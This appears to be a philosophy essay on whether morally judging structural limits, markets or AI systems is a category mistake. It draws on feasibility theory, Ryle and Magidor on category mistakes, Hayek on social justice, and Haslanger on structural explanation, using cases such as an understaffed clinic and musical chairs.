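# Is It a Category Mistake to Judge a Structural Limit Morally? Blame and Evaluation of Social Systems and Artificial Agents

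## The claim and the two arguments for it

People often pass moral judgment on things other than individual people, such as a health service, a housing market, a company, or a computer program that rejects a loan application. A common reply is that the structure was at fault, either because nobody inside it could have produced a better result or because there was only a system and nobody to judge. Some who reply this way also call the moral judgment a category mistake, the philosophers' term for applying a word to a kind of thing it cannot sensibly apply to, as in "the number two is blue". On that view, someone who condemns a market makes a more basic error than judging too harshly, because a market is not the kind of thing that can be condemned. The dispute is old in political philosophy, where it mostly concerns markets and unjust social arrangements, and it has recently come up again in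 writing on artificial intelligence.

### A clinic with ten beds

In an invented case, a clinic has ten beds, and fourteen patients need one tonight. The clinic had sixteen beds, enough for all fourteen patients, until its board closed six last year. The night staff admit ten people and turn away four, one of whom comes to serious harm before morning.

The night staff could not admit all fourteen people, because no effort or kindness would have produced four more beds by midnight. But the number of beds did not determine which four people the staff turned away or what they told them. There are 1,001 ways to pick four people out of fourteen, and the staff may have chosen by medical need, by order of arrival, or by who looked least likely to complain. They could have told the four that the clinic was full and another hospital might have room, or that they were not really ill.

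The board could have kept the sixteen beds last year. Tonight neither the board nor the nurses can fix the shortage, because a ward that closed a year ago cannot reopen in an evening. So "the clinic could not admit everyone" is true of the nurses and the board tonight, but false of the board last year. A limit applies to a particular agent at a particular time, and until someone specifies both, the sentence is too vague to excuse or accuse anyone.

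Political philosophers have studied this relativity under the heading of feasibility. Pablo Gilabert and Holly Lawford-Smith proposed an account that Silva (2019) restates and defends in *The Two-Dimensional Analysis of Feasibility*. In its basic form, an outcome is feasible if and only if some agent, individual or collective, would bring it about by performing some action at a given time. The time matters because someone who knows no Portuguese cannot speak it fluently today but might after some years of study. The agent matters too. In Silva's example of American health care reform, a small group of volunteers with day jobs may lack the time and money to campaign at all, whereas a senator can help a fair bill before the chamber simply by voting for it.

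The account also separates hard constraints, such as the laws of nature, which rule an outcome out, from soft constraints, which only make it less likely. Institutions, money, culture and other people's unwillingness can be soft constraints. An agent's own unwillingness does not count as one, so the clinic's board could cite the ministry's refusal to fund it as an excuse, but not its own unwillingness to spend the money. Silva adds that the risk of losing office does not affect what a senator can do, though he acknowledges that some writers on feasibility disagree.

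David Wiens objects to this division. Resources are finite and good causes compete for them, so he thinks it makes little sense to call each cause feasible on its own when nobody could achieve them all together. The board might say, for example, that six more beds would have meant closing the dialysis unit. Silva answers that we should first ask whether the agent could bring about this one outcome, and only then what the agent should do with everything else in view. That order seems better for judging people. Keeping the dialysis unit open may be an excellent reason for closing the beds, but closing them is still a choice. If every trade-off counted as an impossibility, hardly any decision about money would be open to criticism.

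The board may say about its funder what the nurses say about the board. Perhaps the ministry cut the grant, and perhaps tax revenue had fallen. Each step back introduces an earlier agent, and we have to ask again what that agent could have done at the time. Sometimes we find a person who was fairly free to act differently. The cases are much harder when the shortage is the combined result of ordinary actions by thousands of people.

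### Limits, options, evaluation, wrongness, blame

A *structural limit* is a bound on what an agent or system can achieve that comes from the arrangement of its parts, rules or circumstances rather than from its effort or intentions. The clinic's ten beds are an example. This definition covers only one of the things structures do. In *Structural Responsibility*, Marin (2024) complains that writers on structural injustice too often treat structure only as a constraint on action. The complaint is fair in the clinic's case, because the same arrangement that stops the nurses from admitting an eleventh patient lets them admit the first ten.

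An agent's *remaining options* are the courses of action that a structural limit leaves open to it at a given time. For the night staff, these are the 1,001 selections and everything they could say to the people they send away.

*Moral evaluation* is the widest of the moral terms, covering any judgment that something is morally good or bad, whether or not anyone is responsible for it. "It is terrible that sick people went home untreated" is a moral evaluation that blames nobody. *Wrongness* is narrower, because something is wrong only if it goes against what morality requires. The difference matters a good deal to the person harmed. Estlund (2020), in *What's Unjust About Structural Injustice?*, points out that resentment and indignation fit a wrong in a way they do not fit a misfortune.

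To *blame* an agent is to hold it responsible for a wrong, typically with resentment, indignation or a demand for an answer. The philosopher J. J. C. Smart, whose view the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarizes, contrasted blame with dispraise, which is mere grading, of the kind a shopper does with apples. A professor who writes in a reference that a young philosopher's prose is poor has dispraised him without blaming him. According to Zheng (2021), in *Moral Criticism and Structural Injustice*, a judgment of blameworthiness has two components, that the act was wrong and that the agent was fully responsible for it, and the first can hold without the second. A nurse who sends home the sickest patient because a laboratory mixed up two charts has arguably done the wrong thing, but nobody should blame her.

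### The inability argument

One argument for the category-mistake claim starts from what people could and could not do.

1. The failure was due to a structural limit.
2. So nobody could have avoided it.
3. Moral judgment applies only to what somebody could have avoided.
4. To apply it to anything else is a category mistake.

It follows that anyone who morally condemns the failure makes a category mistake. The argument is appealing because of cases like the night nurse's. Almost everyone would agree that it is unfair to blame her for the missing beds, and the principle that ought implies can (an agent has a duty to do only what it is able to do) seems to explain why.

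The clinic example casts the most doubt on the step from the limit to "nobody could have avoided it". That step holds only if the limit bound every relevant agent at every relevant time, and a limit that binds the people on duty tonight may result from a decision somebody else made last year. Anyone making the argument therefore has to show both that a structure blocked the better outcome and that nobody could have changed the structure.

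The premise that moral judgment applies only to the avoidable has a different problem. "Moral judgment" might mean evaluation, a finding of wrongness, or blame, and the premise is much more plausible about blame than about evaluation. Zheng makes a related point about criticism. An instructor can usefully show a rock climber how she would have to move to reach the top, even when the climber is physically unable to make the move. Zheng thinks that some moral criticism works like this, as feedback on the distance between what an agent does and an ideal. If she is right, one kind of moral response still applies when the agent could not have done better. A defender of the inability argument might answer that feedback is too mild to count as the condemnation at issue. That answer has some force, but it requires narrowing the premise.

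The charge of a category mistake is also open to question. "The night nurse is to blame for the missing beds" sounds false, and unjust to the nurse, but people understand it well enough to deny it. It does not obviously fail in the same way as "the number two is blue". Someone could accept the rest of the argument and conclude only that the condemnation is mistaken, not that it is a category mistake.

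### The wrong-subject argument

The other argument has nothing to do with what anyone could have avoided. It concerns the kind of thing under judgment.

1. Words such as "just", "wrong" and "guilty" apply only to agents and to what agents do.
2. A market, or a machine, is not an agent.
3. So the words misfire when people use them of a market or a machine.

The economist Friedrich Hayek gave the best-known version for markets. Tomasi, in *Free market fairness*, quotes his remark that the phrase "social justice", applied to a market society, is nonsense rather than an error, like the phrase "a moral stone". *Hayekian Social Justice* gives his reasoning: calling an outcome just or unjust implies that some moral agent produced it, well or badly, but nobody deliberately produces the distribution of income in a market. It emerges from many separate transactions, so it is neither just nor unjust.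 An Econlib article illustrates the idea with the death of the playwright Ödön von Horváth, who was killed by a falling branch on the Champs-Élysées during a thunderstorm. Because the tree intended nothing, his death was not an injustice on Hayek's view. Hayek also called the idea of social justice "anthropomorphism" and "superstition", among other names (Lister, 2011, *Mirage of Social Justice*).

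Estlund grants that when people get angry at a stone after stubbing a toe on it, their anger is a borrowed reaction, a response to mere bad luck as if it were a wrong. But an unjust social structure may not be like the stone. Many political philosophers believe that a society can wrong some of its members through the way its positions and rules combine, even when no individual in it does wrong. Anyone who believes this rejects the premise that moral words apply only to agents and their acts. Estlund asks how there can be a wrong without culprits, and he was still examining the question five years after that draft, in a talk titled *Is Purely Structural Wrong an Illusion?* (Estlund, 2025).

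A more recent and narrower version of the claim concerns machines. Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, argues that large language models, the systems behind current chatbots, are not fit subjects of moral responsibility. He thinks a responsible agent must be able to take an action as its own and answer for it, which requires states that mean something to the agent itself. A thermometer that shows the wrong temperature is malfunctioning but has not made a mistake, because the reading means something only to the people who use it. Keshet thinks the same is true of language models. A model computes probabilities for the next piece of text and draws one at random, and Keshet denies that this kind of variation is choice. Yet he does not claim that every moral term is misapplied to machines. He accepts that people can evaluate a model's output by moral standards, and he leaves responsibility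 with the designers, deployers, users and institutions.

Philosophers disagree about the premise that a machine is not an agent. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) describes two camps. The accommodating camp holds that a sufficiently complex artificial system could in principle have the capacities that moral agency requires. Sceptics reply that present systems lack consciousness, moral understanding or the ability to act for reasons. The paper itself proposes that both camps are wrong to focus on the system's properties, because this kind of moral standing depends on a position that people confer within a shared practice.

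The inability argument and the wrong-subject argument are independent, although people can use "it was the system" to mean either. The night nurse is plainly an agent, and her defence is that she could not admit everyone. In a market, a different tax law might have changed the distribution of income, so the outcome was avoidable, but Hayek's wrong-subject objection still applies. Refuting one argument therefore does not refute the other. The following sections test the premises separately, and the last section weighs the results.

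| Premise | Tested in |
|---|---|
| The failure was due to a structural limit | Structural limits and what they explain |
| Nobody could have avoided it | Organizations and staff who say the system left no choice; Mathematical limits on AI systems and the choices they leave |
| Moral judgment applies only to the avoidable | Whether anyone can be obliged to do the impossible; Calling something bad, calling it wrong, and blaming someone |
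| Judging the unavoidable is a category mistake, and moral words misfire on non-agents | What makes a statement a category mistake |
| Moral words apply only to agents and what they do | Hayek's argument that market outcomes cannot be unjust; Injustice without a wrongdoer |
| A market or a machine is not an agent | Hayek's argument that market outcomes cannot be unjust (markets); Whether AI agents can be blamed (machines) |

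### Reading a limit as a vice, and as an acquittal

People can mistake a limit for a moral failing, as when a relative of one of the four patients calls the nurse heartless because there was no bed. They can also make the opposite mistake and treat a limit as proof that no one is to blame, as the chair of the board might by pointing to the full ward and saying that nothing could be done.

The political theorist Iris Marion Young found the first confusion in American arguments about welfare. *Reconceiving Responsibility* (Godoy, 2013), a review of her last book, summarizes her account of a shift that began in the early 1980s and led to the welfare reform act of 1996. Politicians and academics came to attribute poverty less to economic structures and more to a lack of personal responsibility among the poor. Young objected that this way of talking ignores the background conditions of poor people's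 choices and examines only the conduct of the poor, as if everyone else had met their own responsibilities. She used poor eyesight to show how a limit can pass for a personal defect. It stops someone from being a good civil engineer only in a society that fails to offer training and work to people with different physical abilities.

Hannah Arendt, a political theorist who had reported on the trial of Adolf Eichmann, an organizer of the Nazi deportations of Jews, attacked the opposite confusion. In *Personal Responsibility Under Dictatorship* (1964, reprinted 2023), she describes the outcry that followed whenever anyone blamed a particular person for the crimes of the period instead of historical trends or some hidden necessity. She thought talk of collective guilt had much the same effect, since if everyone is guilty, nobody in particular is. According to a 1964 Harvard Crimson report of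 her lecture on the subject, she called the "cog" theory moral evasion. That theory holds that a functionary such as Eichmann is not responsible for the crimes of the government he serves.

Young did not want to give up personal responsibility. One of her objections to the welfare debate was that it assumed poverty must come from either structures or personal choices, never both. An official who cites the system as a complete defence makes the same assumption. The clinic case involved both a limit and choices, and to separate them one has to ask what each agent could have done at the time, which can be hard to establish. When the court suggested to Eichmann that he could have escaped his duties, he replied that such alternatives were legends invented after the war. That was a claim about his remaining options, and the way to test it was to find out what had happened to people who refused.

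## What makes a statement a category mistake

The Oxford philosopher Gilbert Ryle coined the phrase "category mistake". Ryle (1949) introduces it in *Descartes’ myth*, the first chapter of *The Concept of Mind*, with the example of a foreigner visiting Oxford or Cambridge for the first time. His hosts show him colleges, libraries, playing fields, museums and offices, and he then asks where the university is. The university is just the way the colleges, libraries and offices work together, so he has already seen it, but he expects one more building. A child makes the same mistake if he watches a division's battalions, batteries and squadrons march past and asks when the division is coming.

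The visitor and the child have not learned how to use a word, but Ryle cared more about people who use a word correctly in daily life and go wrong when they think abstractly. John Doe can talk sense about the Average Taxpayer, but if he thinks of the Average Taxpayer as a fellow citizen, he will wonder why they never meet in the street. Ryle thought that philosophers since Descartes had made a similar mistake about the mind. They saw that physics alone cannot describe thinking and feeling, and concluded that the mind must be a second thing alongside the body, with causes of its own. Ryle agreed that people think, but he held that listing thoughts alongside bodily movements is a mistake, like claiming to have bought a left glove, a right glove and a pair of gloves.

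According to Ryle, theorists who modelled the mind on a machine inferred that it obeys rigid laws of its own, and so that responsibility and merit do not apply to people at all. He used the charge of a category mistake to defend moral language against this theory. People who call it a category mistake to condemn a market or a health service may be right, but they cannot cite Ryle in support, because they use the charge to argue that moral language does not apply.

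Arguments about institutions do sometimes contain Ryle's kind of mistake. Suppose an inspector interviews the nurses, managers and board of the ten-bed clinic, clears all of them, and then names "the system" as the remaining suspect. She has treated the system as one more member of staff. Her mistake does not show that the system cannot be judged. Ryle's visitor was wrong to look for the university among the colleges, but he could still sensibly call it rich or badly run.

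### Why there is no agreed definition

Ryle gave examples of category mistakes but no definition, and no definition since has been generally accepted. *Category Mistakes*, Ofra Magidor's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, reviews the attempts. One dictionary describes the error as giving something a quality that "can only properly be assigned to things of another category". If "properly" means "truly", then "two is odd" would be a category mistake, because only odd numbers are truly odd, but the sentence is merely false. If "properly" means "grammatically", then "the boys eats" would be a category mistake, though it is only bad grammar. The usual short definition has the same weakness, because it relies on what a word can "sensibly" apply to.

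Ryle's test puts two things in different categories if a sentence makes sense about one but not the other. "Gilbert Ryle is in bed" makes sense and "Saturday is in bed" does not, so a man and a day belong to different categories. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Category Mistakes* give J. J. C. Smart's reply that the test would also separate chairs from tables, because "the seat of the chair is hard" makes sense and "the seat of the table is hard" does not. In Hebrew it would even separate socks from shoes, because the language has a special verb for putting on socks that sounds absurd with shoes. Dancy (2014), in *Ryle and Strawson on category mistakes*, judged Peter Strawson's attempt to improve on Ryle less than fully successful. Malik (2021), in *Criteria for Identifying Category Mistakes*, thinks category mistakes are acts that certain sentences indicate, not the sentences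 themselves.

Most philosophers therefore work from examples. A category mistake is a sentence that is odd in the same way as "the number two is blue". In the interview *category mistakes*, Magidor told Marshall that there is surprisingly little disagreement about which sentences count. But that agreement concerns sentences about blue numbers and sleeping ideas, and it does not obviously extend to "the market is unjust". Anyone who calls that sentence a category mistake needs to give some reason to think it resembles the clear cases.

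### What is wrong with "the number two is blue"

In 1965 the linguist Noam Chomsky argued that sentences like "sincerity admires the boy" are ungrammatical. On his theory, nouns carry features such as "animate" or "abstract", and this sentence breaks a rule because "admire" needs an animate subject. Grammar seems to need these features anyway to explain what is wrong with "the book who is next to the table", which supports the theory. But the oddness changes with the topic of conversation, and grammar does not. "The thing I am thinking about is blue" is fine from someone thinking about a sofa but odd from someone thinking about the number two.

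A more popular view is that category mistakes are grammatical but meaningless. This fits the fact that they seem to make no sense. But "Jane dreamt that her toothbrush was pregnant" makes sense and may be true. If the meaning of that sentence depends on the meanings of its parts, then "her toothbrush was pregnant" must mean something too. Some philosophers deny that reports of dreams and beliefs work this way, so the argument is not conclusive.

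By the mid-twentieth century, the dominant view was that category mistakes are meaningless, but a few philosophers disagreed. Arthur Prior complained in 1954 that anyone who thought category mistakes false "must nowadays count themselves among the heretics". W. V. O. Quine in 1960 called the dominant view "just a spontaneous revulsion against silly sentences". For Prior and Quine, "the number two is blue" is an ordinary false sentence. But its falsity doesn't explain why it sounds odd, since "2 + 2 = 5" is also obviously false and nobody is tempted to call it meaningless.

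Another option is that category mistakes have a meaning but are neither true nor false. Jane's dream is then no problem, because a true report can contain a sentence that has no truth value. The main argument against this view comes from Timothy Williamson and uses two principles that seem to be part of what "true" and "false" mean:

1. The claim that two is blue is true if and only if two is blue.
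2. The claim that two is blue is false if and only if two is not blue.

Suppose the claim that two is blue is neither true nor false. Since it is not true, the first principle implies that two is not blue. Since it is not false, the second implies that it is not the case that two is not blue. These conclusions contradict each other, so a defender of the view has to give up one of the principles. Some philosophers would do so anyway to deal with paradoxes such as "this sentence is false". Manuel García-Carpintero, who reviewed Magidor's book for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, thinks the principles are safe only in unproblematic cases and calls the argument specious.

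Magidor's own account relies on presupposition, which is what a speaker expects others in the conversation to take for granted. Someone who says "George stopped smoking" presupposes that George used to smoke. Someone who calls a thing blue presupposes that it has a colour, and "the number two is blue" sounds odd because hardly anyone takes it for granted that numbers have colours. Negation supports the account, since "George has not stopped smoking" still presupposes that he smoked, and "the number two is not blue" is as odd as the original. The oddness disappears in "if numbers have colours, then the number two is blue", as the account predicts, because the if-clause supplies the missing assumption.

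One objection is that the account does not say what is special about category mistakes, since "The king of France is bald" also has a failed presupposition but is not a category mistake. *The Presuppositional Account of Category Mistakes (2017)* objects instead that the account does not cover all category mistakes. Magidor also holds, with Prior and Quine, that category mistakes are true or false. She told Marshall that if God asked you to bet on whether "two is green" is true or false, you would surely bet on "false". García-Carpintero accepts that the sentence has a failed presupposition but doubts that it is false, because he cannot see what would make it false apart from our stipulating it.

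Exactly what a speaker presupposes matters a good deal for moral words. Nicholas Asher, who also favours a presuppositional account, thinks the presuppositions concern broad types, so that only a physical object can be green. Magidor thinks they are more specific. A mathematician can say that polynomials as well as numbers are prime or composite, and then add, "This polynomial, for example, is prime." This sounds fine, although everyone present knows that a polynomial is not a number. If "unjust" worked as Asher's account suggests and required an agent, "the market is unjust" would be a category mistake whatever the market was like. If it required only something that can be just or unjust, a political philosopher could say without a category mistake that economic arrangements as well as acts are just or unjust, and that this one is unjust, though she might be wrong.

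Magidor (2016), in *Response to Abrusán, Shaw, and Elbourne*, gives the example of "space-time is curved", which would plausibly have sounded like a clear category mistake before the theory of relativity, even though it was true. How absurd a sentence sounds is therefore good evidence of what its hearers take for granted, but much weaker evidence about the thing they are discussing.

### Testing four moral sentences

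The debate suggests some tests for a disputed sentence. One is to negate it. The negation of an ordinary falsehood is an ordinary truth, while the negation of a category mistake is usually just as odd. (The test should ignore the "not" in "Jill is not happy, she is elated", which objects to a choice of word.)

Another test is to change what the speakers take for granted. "The priest is pregnant" can sound like a category mistake to people who assume that all priests are men, but not to people who know that some churches ordain women. When changing an assumption removes the oddness, we can ask whether the original assumption was true.

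We can also ask how someone could deny the sentence. A person who denies an ordinary accusation can give reasons about the particular case, such as that the accused was at home that night, but a person who denies that the number two is blue can only object that numbers in general have no colours. This is a more useful test than asking whether anyone could believe the sentence, because it makes sense to report that a child believes two is blue.

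These tests are better at ruling out a category mistake than at confirming one, since "George stopped smoking" can fail the negation test without being a category mistake.

"The hurricane is guilty" is the best candidate for a category mistake among the moral sentences. "The hurricane is not guilty" sounds equally odd, as if a court had acquitted it. The only reply to either sentence is that storms cannot be guilty of anything, whatever their path or wind speed. Both sentences would sound less odd to people who believed that storms were persons with wills. Oddness also comes in degrees. Magidor finds it less odd to say that a rock is thinking about relativity than to say that a number is, and calling a hurricane guilty is probably less odd than calling a number guilty.

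"The clinic should have admitted all fourteen" is not a category mistake. Someone can deny it by citing a fact about that clinic: "No, it should not have, because it had only ten beds." The sentence might well have been true if the clinic had still had the sixteen beds it had the year before. Some philosophers think that anyone who says an agent ought to do something presupposes that the agent can do it. On that view the sentence does have a failed presupposition, but the failure, as in the example of George's smoking, depends on the facts of the case and not on what kind of thing a clinic is.

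Whether "the market is unjust" sounds like a category mistake depends on the listener's assumptions, as in the example of the pregnant priest. It does to people who assume that only the deliberate acts of agents can be unjust, while others hear a claim they could argue about. A defender of free trade who replies that the market is not unjust, because everyone agreed to the exchanges, is denying the sentence in the ordinary way. Hayek, who compared calling the market just or unjust to calling a stone moral, would have rejected both the accusation and the denial. He may have been right about justice, but the oddness he heard doesn't show that he was, because it came from the assumption in dispute.

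Ryle's view of language gives another reason for caution. He thought most words have different but closely related meanings in different contexts, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gilbert Ryle* illustrates this with "is just". "Just" may not mean quite the same thing when we apply it to a judge and to a tax. If so, the fact that a tax lacks a judge's intentions is a poor argument against calling it unjust. Critics of the tax also need to be careful not to carry over the anger that would suit a corrupt judge.

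"The chatbot is dishonest" can be read in several ways. If it means that the chatbot tends to produce statements at odds with the information available to it, then "it is not dishonest, its information was out of date" is a reasonable denial that someone could check. If dishonesty is a fault of character, then a philosopher such as Keshet, who thinks that language models cannot answer for what they produce, should find "the chatbot is honest" just as misplaced as "the chatbot is dishonest". The speaker may also mean the company that built the chatbot, as a waiter who says "the ham sandwich left without paying" means a customer. Listeners don't treat the waiter's sentence as a mistake. García-Carpintero thinks that even Ryle's question about the location of the university is a borderline case, because it involves a similar shift from one thing to another.

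### Four complaints that go by one name

People who call a moral judgment a "category error" may be making any of four complaints, only one of which is that the judgment is a true category mistake, such as calling a hurricane guilty.

Often, though, the judgment is simply false. Suppose a patient's sister says that the night staff turned him away because he was poor. If they chose patients by medical need, she has made a factual mistake, which the admission notes may reveal, rather than a category mistake.

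An invalid inference is a different error from a category mistake. Each statement makes sense and may even be true, but one does not follow from the other. "The shortage of beds explains why four people went home, so no one is to blame" is invalid because the board may have caused a shortage it could have avoided. The argument that the board is to blame, so the shortage does not explain what happened, is also invalid. Both arguments need the further premise that explanation and blame exclude each other.

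Ryle thought philosophy should work through apparent conflicts of this sort. In one of his examples, a sailor toils in a storm voluntarily but reluctantly. The two adverbs seem to conflict, but a man can volunteer for work he does not want to do. Ryle found a similar and more persistent conflict in our belief that people are responsible agents in a world of physical causes. Physical causes may rule out responsibility, but showing this requires an argument beyond calling blame a category error.

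The remaining complaint is that a demand is unfair. If the sister tells the nurse that she should have found four more beds, the nurse can object that nobody is entitled to ask that of her. This objection is a moral judgment, and it is still one when an official makes it by calling the demand a category error, even though it then looks like a point about logic. The demand may also rest on a falsehood, because if nobody has a duty to do the impossible, it is untrue that the nurse should have found the beds.

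It matters whether a category mistake is false or meaningless, because we can use evidence to argue about a false claim, whereas people dismiss nonsense in advance. Ryle hoped to dissolve philosophical puzzles by exposing them as category mistakes, and many of his followers concluded that questions resting on such mistakes were not worth pursuing. That seems right for the question of whether a hurricane is guilty. But Magidor argues that if category mistakes are meaningful and either true or false, then a question put in meaningful words has an answer, however strange it sounds. Even someone who thinks category mistakes are meaningless must first show that the disputed sentence is one.

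Suppose the four patients' families say that closing six beds was unjust. If their claim is false, the board can try to show this from its accounts, the ministry's letters and the number of patients it expected at the time, and the families can challenge the figures. But the board does not have to open its files if the claim is nonsense.

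## Structural limits and what they explain

The inability argument moves from "the failure was due to a structural limit" to "nobody could have avoided it". But there can be excellent evidence for the first claim, which explains the failure, without much evidence for the second, which is about ability.

### Ten players and nine chairs

Ten people play a round of musical chairs with nine chairs, and when the music stops Ann has no seat. Someone who asks why Ann is standing may want to know why anybody is standing at all, and the answer is that there were ten players, nine chairs and a rule against sharing. Or they may want to know why Ann is standing rather than Ben, and the answer is that Ann was the slowest to reach a chair.

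The number of chairs, not the players' speed, explains why somebody is standing, because if all ten players trained for a month, one of them would still have no chair. Speed explains why Ann is the one standing, since the number of chairs was the same for her as for Ben.

The philosopher Alan Garfinkel made the general point in *Forms of Explanation* (1981) that to explain something is to say why it happened rather than certain alternatives. Haslanger (2015), in *What is a (Social) Structural Explanation?*, builds on Garfinkel's example of a class of fifty students. The teacher decides in advance to give one A, 24 Bs and 25 Cs, and Mary, who wrote a thoughtful and original final, gets the A. The quality of her final does not fully explain her grade, since other students may also have written thoughtful finals. She got the A because hers was the best. The arrangement determines which facts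 about a person matter, so Ann may be quick by most standards and still be left standing, only because the other nine were quicker.

Garfinkel calls a restriction like the teacher's curve a structural condition because it reduces the number of possible outcomes that an explanation has to rule out. If each of fifty students can get one of three grades, there are 3⁵⁰ possible sets of results, or about 7 × 10²³. The curve permits about 3 × 10¹⁵ of these, roughly one in 227 million.

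In a game of musical chairs with ten players and nine chairs, each player ends up either sitting or standing, which gives 1,024 combinations. The shortage of chairs rules out only the one in which all ten sit. If we add that the players want seats and take any that are free, ten combinations remain, one for each possible loser, and the players' speeds determine which one occurs. So even in this simple case, the structure explains why at least one person is standing, but we also need the players' wishes to explain why only one is.

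The game also shows why helping individuals may not reduce a shortage. If the ten players are equally quick, each has a one-in-ten chance of losing. If Ann practises until she never loses, the chance for each of the others rises to one in nine, because exactly one player must still lose.

Writers on poverty like the example for this reason. Rank, Yoon and Hirschl (2003), in *American Poverty as a Structural Failing*, accept that individual characteristics help to explain who loses out in the economy, but they argue that its structure explains why anyone does. The housing researcher Gregg Colburn described to audiences in Bend a game with ten players, one of whom, John, struggles with addiction and has been drinking (Bend Bulletin, *How musical chairs helps understand homelessness*, 2024). John can still sit down if there are ten chairs, but if there are nine he will probably lose, and an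 observer who looks only at him will probably attribute the loss to his drinking.

### Explanations that leave out the details

Some social scientists doubt that a structure can explain anything by itself. People act on their own beliefs and desires, so it is hard to see how a high rate of urbanization, for example, could affect what they do except through their minds. Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit replied in 1992 with an analogy, which the survey article *Social structural explanation* retells. If someone boils water in a closed flask, the flask eventually cracks. We could explain the crack by tracing the particular molecules that hit the glass and their speeds, which is a process explanation. Or we could say that the water was boiling and the flask was closed. Jackson and Pettit call the second a *program explanation*, because it cites a condition that more or less ensures the result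 whatever the details. It gives less detail about this flask but applies to every closed flask of boiling water.

Housing in the United States is a social example. White homeowners often support strict land-use rules, which raise prices and so keep many people of colour out of the neighbourhood. The political scientist Jessica Trounstine argues that, once such policies exist, the choices of more and less racially resentful homeowners can be impossible to tell apart, because both want stable property values, good schools and low crime. The incentives explain the pattern for a range of motives, just as the boiling explains the crack for a range of molecular paths.

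It does not follow that the homeowners had to vote as they did. *Atomism versus holism in social ontology* (2023), a blog post on Jackson and Pettit, separates the question of whether people in a structure are free from the question of whether structures or individuals come first in explanation. That seems right, since a homeowner, unlike a molecule that cannot decide to spare the glass, can vote for cheaper housing and accept a lower price for her own house.

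### Positions and the people who fill them

Haslanger begins her account with an example in which she puts a dog treat in a ball and throws the ball, which rolls down a hill into a gully. It is better to explain where the treat ended up by saying that it was inside a ball that rolled into the gully than by describing each of the treat's movements. This explanation would still hold if the treat or the throw were different, or if the wind were stronger. According to Sterken, it is also simpler and makes it easier to see how to intervene.

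For Haslanger, a structure is a whole whose parts constrain one another through their relations. She distinguishes the positions in a structure from the people who occupy them, as we distinguish the office of vice president from the person who holds it. A structural explanation of what someone did refers to that person's position and its relations to other positions, so it applies to anyone in that position.

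Her main example is a couple, Lisa and Larry, who have equal talent, education and experience and no prejudices about gender roles. They have a baby in a town where they cannot afford decent childcare and where women earn on average 75% of what men earn. At typical wages, the household would lose a third more income if Larry gave up work than if Lisa did, so Lisa leaves her job. Many couples make the same calculation, employers come to expect women to leave, and women's pay stays low. Saying that Lisa wanted what was best for her family does not explain why she left and Larry did not, because Larry wanted that too.

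Haslanger describes leaving work as Lisa's "only real option". She adds that Lisa could have done otherwise as an individual, even leaving Larry and the baby, but not as a mother and wife in that system. Saying that Lisa could not do something *as a wife and mother* means that it did not fit the position as the structure defines it. Haslanger does not claim that Lisa was unable to do otherwise at all, which the inability argument needs for its premise "nobody could have avoided it".

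In *What is social structural explanation?*, Ross (2023) accepts that structures explain by constraining people but rejects the comparison with parts and wholes. Her example is Jason, a poor man whose factory shift starts at 6 a.m. The city cuts his bus route to save money, his manager says there is no other shift, and he loses his job. Jason is part of a family, a church community and the population of the Earth, but none of these wholes explains why he lost his job. Ross instead treats structure and individual choice as causes that interact. She illustrates this with an electrical circuit, borrowed from Fred Dretske, in which a switch determines when something happens and the wiring determines whether it is a light or a bell. On her view, a structure sets the range of available outcomes and a person selects among them, though sometimes the range contains only one.

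Her version seems more useful for judging people. It requires us to ask in each case how much choice the structure left them, whereas the treat in the ball never had any.

### The replacement test

These accounts suggest that we can check whether an outcome is structural by putting different people in the same positions, with the same rules and resources, and seeing whether the outcome returns. If ten strangers replace Ann and the other players, one of them will still have no chair. If a new team takes over at the ten-bed clinic on a night with fourteen patients, it will still turn at least four away. Accident investigators use a related test, associated with the psychologist James Reason, when they ask whether a colleague would have made the same error.

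The result depends on how precisely we describe the outcome. Suppose the night staff told the four patients that they were not really ill. A new team would still send four people home, but it might well tell them the truth. Turning the patients away is structural and lying to them is not, although both happened on the same night under the same shortage.

The test's result also depends on who the replacements are. In a licensing office where pay is low and every clerk takes bribes, the whole staff might change over ten years while the bribery continues. The bribery would then pass the test, and low pay would probably be a large part of the explanation. But each clerk could have refused, so the test would have identified something that people in that position reliably do, not something they cannot help doing. A stricter version would fill the positions with people determined to prevent the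 outcome. Honest clerks would end the bribery on their first day, whereas ten unselfish players in a game of musical chairs still could not all sit down unless they changed the rules to allow sharing a chair.

Only the stricter version bears directly on ability, but nearly all real evidence concerns the ordinary version. When staff turn over or a new party takes office, the newcomers mostly resemble the people they replaced, and they rarely come solely to prevent one particular result.

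Even the strict version cannot show what any one person could have done. No player could have prevented someone from losing, but any of the other nine could have kept Ann from losing by giving her a seat. The test also keeps the arrangement fixed, so it cannot show whether somebody could have changed it, for example by setting out ten chairs instead of nine. Comparing different arrangements is a better way to find out. In remarks published by Spotlight on Poverty, Rank says that the United States is almost the only industrialized country without universal healthcare. If most comparable countries provide something, it is hard to argue that no government could.

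### Whether attitudes still explain anything

If different people would have produced the same outcome, their attitudes may seem irrelevant to explaining it. Haslanger makes this point against philosophers who explain racial and gender inequality by implicit bias, prejudice people can have without knowing it. Zheng's *Bias, Structure, and Injustice* summarizes Haslanger's cases. A couple makes the wife the main caregiver because only she gets parental leave. A teacher disciplines a Black student fairly, but the student and his friends have met so much racism that they disengage from the class. Jason loses his bus. The constraints explain what the people in these cases did, whether or not they are prejudiced. Haslanger concludes that implicit bias is at best tangential to achieving justice.

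Haslanger's critics raise several objections. Alex Madva argues that some structural accounts treat bias only as an effect of social conditions and never as a cause of them. People's goals affect what they notice, and what they notice affects how they act on the world. The line between structures and attitudes is also unclear. A social norm is part of a structure, but it exists partly because of people's beliefs about what they ought to do. Zheng goes further and proposes that implicit biases are a special kind of social structure. Sterken objects that the structures Haslanger invokes are too large. The parental leave policy at Lisa's workplace may explain why she left her job better than the general relation between wives, mothers and work does.

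Haslanger agrees that Lisa's decision triggered her leaving, and that her beliefs and desires lay behind the decision. But she denies that those attitudes explain why so many women in Lisa's position decide the same way. Contrastive questions settle part of the dispute, because attitudes can explain why one clerk refused a bribe when the others took one, even if low pay explains why bribery is common.

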